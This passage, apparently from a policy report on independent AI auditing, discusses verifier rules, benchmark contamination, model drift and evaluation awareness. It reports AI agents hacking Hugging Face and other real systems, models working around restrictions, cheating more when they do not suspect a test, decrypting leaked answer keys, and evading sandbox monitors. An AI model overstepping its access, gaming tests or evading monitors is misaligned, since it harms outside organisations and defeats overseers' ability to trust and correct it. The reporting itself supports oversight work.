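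The Hugging Face attack also shows why records matter. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert from an internal monitoring tool. An outsider sending prompts to OpenAI's public models could not have discovered this.

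### What access testers get now

Access still depends mostly on what a developer agrees to. A typical buyer can only send prompts, while METR got more, including raw reasoning and answers from staff, but only for one incident and a limited period. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The proposal would let investigators run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

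In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the law require developers of advanced AI to work with independent evaluators. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would get the developer's most capable models, an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own review and could criticise the developer's conduct, but could not disclose confidential information. The summary doesn't mention access to a model's internals.

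Illinois legislators went further than California's, passing a bill in May that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials reasonably necessary for the work. A draft federal bill would require audits twice a year by licensed verifiers with access to staff and unredacted records.

Casper and colleagues also recommended that auditors disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing this. California's agency could make such disclosure a condition of designation, which would cost almost nothing. Buyers could then see immediately whether the auditor of an "independently verified" model had spent a week prompting it or had searched its training data.

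### Is independent verification worth paying for?

The best argument for independent verification is that most buyers can't do the work themselves. A dental practice that wants a chatbot to book appointments can try fifty questions, but it can't negotiate access to the developer's records or spend $400,000 on analysis. If a thousand customers split the cost of one such investigation, each would pay $400. One shared investigation is also much more efficient than a thousand superficial tests, provided that it covers what the customers have in common. The practice would still have to check details specific to it, such as whether the chatbot gives the right opening hours.

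There may not yet be enough good verifiers. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, business groups called the AI auditing market "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. Their members would pay for the audits, so they have an interest in delaying them, but the complaint is fair. It also supports the part of SB 813 that sets criteria for verifiers before anyone has to use them.

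Certification could favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A $400,000 bill would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, but 20% for a startup with sales of $2 million. SB 813 doesn't force the startup to pay, but the startup might have no real choice if large customers began to insist on a designated verifier. Different rules in different states would add to its disadvantage. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws partly because they could add to regulatory fragmentation, while OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI can afford an audit far more easily than most of its competitors, though its support doesn't prove that the laws favour large companies.

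The agency can limit the problem. The law requires it to accept existing audits that meet its requirements and to avoid duplication as far as practicable. It could also encourage smaller, cheaper assessments for narrow products, since an appointment chatbot needs less scrutiny than a frontier model. The Illinois bill takes a simpler approach and covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

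The risk of lenient verifiers is harder to remove. California's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents deals in which a company pays only if it passes. But a verifier that charges $400,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years has $2 million at stake when it writes its first report. The client can switch verifiers if the report is harsh, and the prospect of losing that income can affect the verdict without anyone breaking the law.

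It would be better if companies paid into a common fund and the agency assigned the verifiers. Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for this reason. SB 813 provides for neither, so California will depend heavily on the agency's willingness to suspend bad verifiers. To do that, the agency will need to look at some of their work. The annual reports the law requires cover a verifier's methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to include the results of individual assessments.

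### Britain's roadmap and the White House framework

Britain has also focused first on the people who do the testing. In September 2025 the technology department published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which identified the quality of assurance, a shortage of skills and limited access to information among the main obstacles to a good market. The department planned to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

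The British plan envisages professional certification for individuals, whereas California will designate organisations. Certifying individuals lets a good auditor take the qualification to a small firm. But it does less to prevent conflicts of interest, because a well-qualified auditor may still work for a firm that can't afford to lose a client. The roadmap's work on access to information fills a gap in SB 813, though voluntary guidance won't help much when a developer refuses to provide access.

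The White House's August 2026 framework is also voluntary, but it concerns model testing. Banks might treat a developer's participation as a sign that its models are trustworthy. That could make the framework less voluntary in practice, because a developer that wanted banks as customers would find it hard to stay out.

A bank could reasonably use participation to narrow a list of suppliers, but it should still run its own tests. A model that does well in tests for national security risks, for example, may still misstate the terms of a mortgage. As with BSI's assessment, the bank should ask for the full results and find out what access the testers had.

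## Whether test results hold after release

A bank that runs its own tests still has to judge how a chatbot will behave once customers start using it. A pass is weaker evidence if the model's training data included the test questions, if customers word their questions differently, if the developer has since changed the model, or if the model detected that it was being tested. Even if the model stays the same, its answers go out of date as banking rules change.

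### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where researchers also publish many benchmarks, so a model can score well by repeating answers it has memorised. Suppose the bank's pass mark is 90% and a model would answer 87% of new questions correctly. If the model has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it scores about 91% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.87) and passes.

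Someone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases. A tester without access can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Some benchmark authors put a unique random string, called a canary, in their files. Developers can use it to filter those files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them.

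A more convincing method is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems to match a popular maths benchmark and checked that people solved both sets about equally often. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of memorisation. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old benchmark's text tended to have larger drops.

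A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so publishing an encrypted answer key is no longer a reliable precaution.

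Keeping test questions hidden, as MLCommons does, mostly prevents models from being trained on them, unless the questions leak. Replacing the questions periodically limits the damage from a leak, but a new set may be harder or easier than the old one. A certifier can compare their difficulty by giving both sets to the same group of people. Without this check, a model's score could fall from one year to the next only because the questions got harder.

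### Small changes in wording

Customers will ask the same question in hundreds of ways, and a benchmark usually tests only one of them. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. The accuracy of one small model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts.

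That result was extreme, and the model is now obsolete, but newer models are also sensitive to wording. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was sensitive to the wording of Yang and colleagues' medical questions. The language a question is asked in can also matter, as it did when ChatGPT answered questions about German restaurant tax.

An overall score can hide this instability. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the tester rewords every question, the chatbot misses 70 of those 900 but correctly answers 70 of the 100 it missed before. The score is still 90%, but the chatbot answered only 830 questions correctly both times.

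A tester can ask each question in several wordings, preferably taken from real users, and count it as passed only if every answer is correct. However, marking five versions of 200 questions takes as long as marking 1,000 different questions and covers far fewer topics.

The tester also has to record the settings, including the standing instructions, the filters and how much reasoning the model may do before answering. On AILuminate, adding a filter alone raised the grades of two Mistral models.

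### A different model under the same name

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

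Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to these measures in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and on this revised test accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

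The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the model's behaviour had clearly changed. The formatting marks alone could have broken a company's software if it ran GPT-4's code automatically.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter ChatGPT's users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, explains that the standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

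Customers can at least see from a new version number that a model has changed, though not by how much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran two versions of an Anthropic model on a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI reported this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

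The 96% figure weakens the evidence from a pass, because very few of the cases show what the model does when it does not suspect a test. But the figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of the test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that was certain could still act as usual.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases, and the model voices suspicion in 960 of them and fails 10 overall, or 1%. That overall score is consistent with different failure rates in the 40 cases without suspicion. The rate in those cases would be about 1% if the failures were spread evenly, but 25% if all 10 occurred there.

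Reporting the two groups separately helps, but 40 cases are too few for a strong claim. Even if the model failed none of them, its failure rate in such cases could be as high as 7%. The 40 may also be unusual cases, such as simple tasks with nothing in them that looks like a test.

Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, notes that outside evaluators rely mainly on a model's reasoning to tell whether it recognizes a test, and they can read that reasoning only if the developer lets them. The group expects more capable models to be better at concealing this recognition. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. China's official tests before release may therefore face the same difficulty.

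### Does recognition change behaviour?

Experiments that change a model's ability to recognise tests give more direct evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described such work in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert harmful behaviour increased when test recognition was removed and decreased when it was added.

peralice got a similar result for Fable 5.2 by adding one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

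*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI with contrasting results, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

They then told the models only that the agent was being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true aim or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. This might explain why peralice's line worked, since it mentions what the benchmark measures, but nobody has tested that explanation.

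Because a safety test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, a certifier can't correct for this by deducting a few points from every score. The effect has to be measured for each model and type of test.

Anthropic's auditors used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This figure doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%, which measures something different. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Predicting the model's behaviour in use would require that estimate.

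### When tests affect the real world

Failures can reach the public even during testing, which is meant to contain them. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

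Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

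Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found nothing else as severe. A certifier that asks a developer about past incidents should therefore also ask which records the developer searched.

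In 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no misconfiguration this time. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the rate of 9 in 43 does not predict how often a general-release model would take such actions.

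In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought that nothing was real. They recreated the AISI exercise in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. Their advice is sound, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake after release.

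Both organisations have tightened their controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

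These controls protect outsiders but can make the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model in a sealed environment may appear less capable than it is, and may more easily detect that it is being tested.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations concern the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on three organisations that Claude reached, and could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could count as a failure of risk assessment even though the AI Act exempts research.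 Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them, because they happened during testing.

### Fixed versions and expiry dates

The simplest protection against unannounced changes is to buy access to a fixed version of a model, which many developers sell under a dated name. A certificate can then name the exact version. But the buyer keeps that version's faults and has to switch to another when the developer retires it.

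An unchanged model version can behave differently if the software that runs it changes. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. At its worst point, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A certifier that tested Sonnet 4 in July would have had no reason to suspect these problems.

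An expiry date on a certificate forces a new test even if nobody has noticed a change. The date is hard to choose because a 12-month certificate can outlast several versions of a model, while a one-month certificate may cost more than a small company can afford. Expiry dates therefore work best as a backstop to retests triggered by particular events.

### What should trigger a retest

The obvious triggers for retesting are a new model, new standing instructions, a changed filter, a new source of documents, a new group of users and a serious incident. The deployer controls some of these and can schedule a test before each change. For the others, it needs a contract that requires the developer to give notice, and some way to detect changes the developer doesn't report. For example, it could ask the product the same 50 questions every morning. That would catch a sudden change in format or a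 sudden increase in refusals, but not a slight loss of accuracy.

Detecting a small decline in accuracy takes many more questions than detecting a large one. Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 92%, which means 60% more wrong answers. A tester who uses a separate sample of questions for each version needs about 1,050 per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 per version, the chance is only about one in seven. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

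The retest should also resemble real use as closely as possible. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes having the new model continue real conversations from a recent product, with identifying details removed. Because these prompts come from ordinary use, they give the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

Few outside certifiers have such conversations, so OpenAI examined whether public ones could replace them. It had five of its models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. A model judge scored the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the results with estimated rates in actual use. They caution that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures or failure rates, because people now use AI differently. The method also suits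 chatbots better than agents, since a new final reply doesn't show what an agent would do over a long task.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring is the only remedy based on the behaviour customers get. A deployer can review a random sample of conversations, follow up complaints and track how often staff correct the model's drafts. The deployer then learns about problems no tester thought of, but only after some customers have received bad answers. Complaints are also an unreliable guide to accuracy, because a shopkeeper who gets illegal advice from a chatbot may not know it is illegal.

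Agents can do damage faster than people can read their records, so companies often use a second model to monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had tested a version of the model without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated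 actions.

Reading a model's reasoning helps less when the model doesn't need to write it down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. So a deployer should also limit the harm an agent can do if the monitor misses something. For example, if a bank's agent only answers questions about payments, the bank can let it read the records but not move money.
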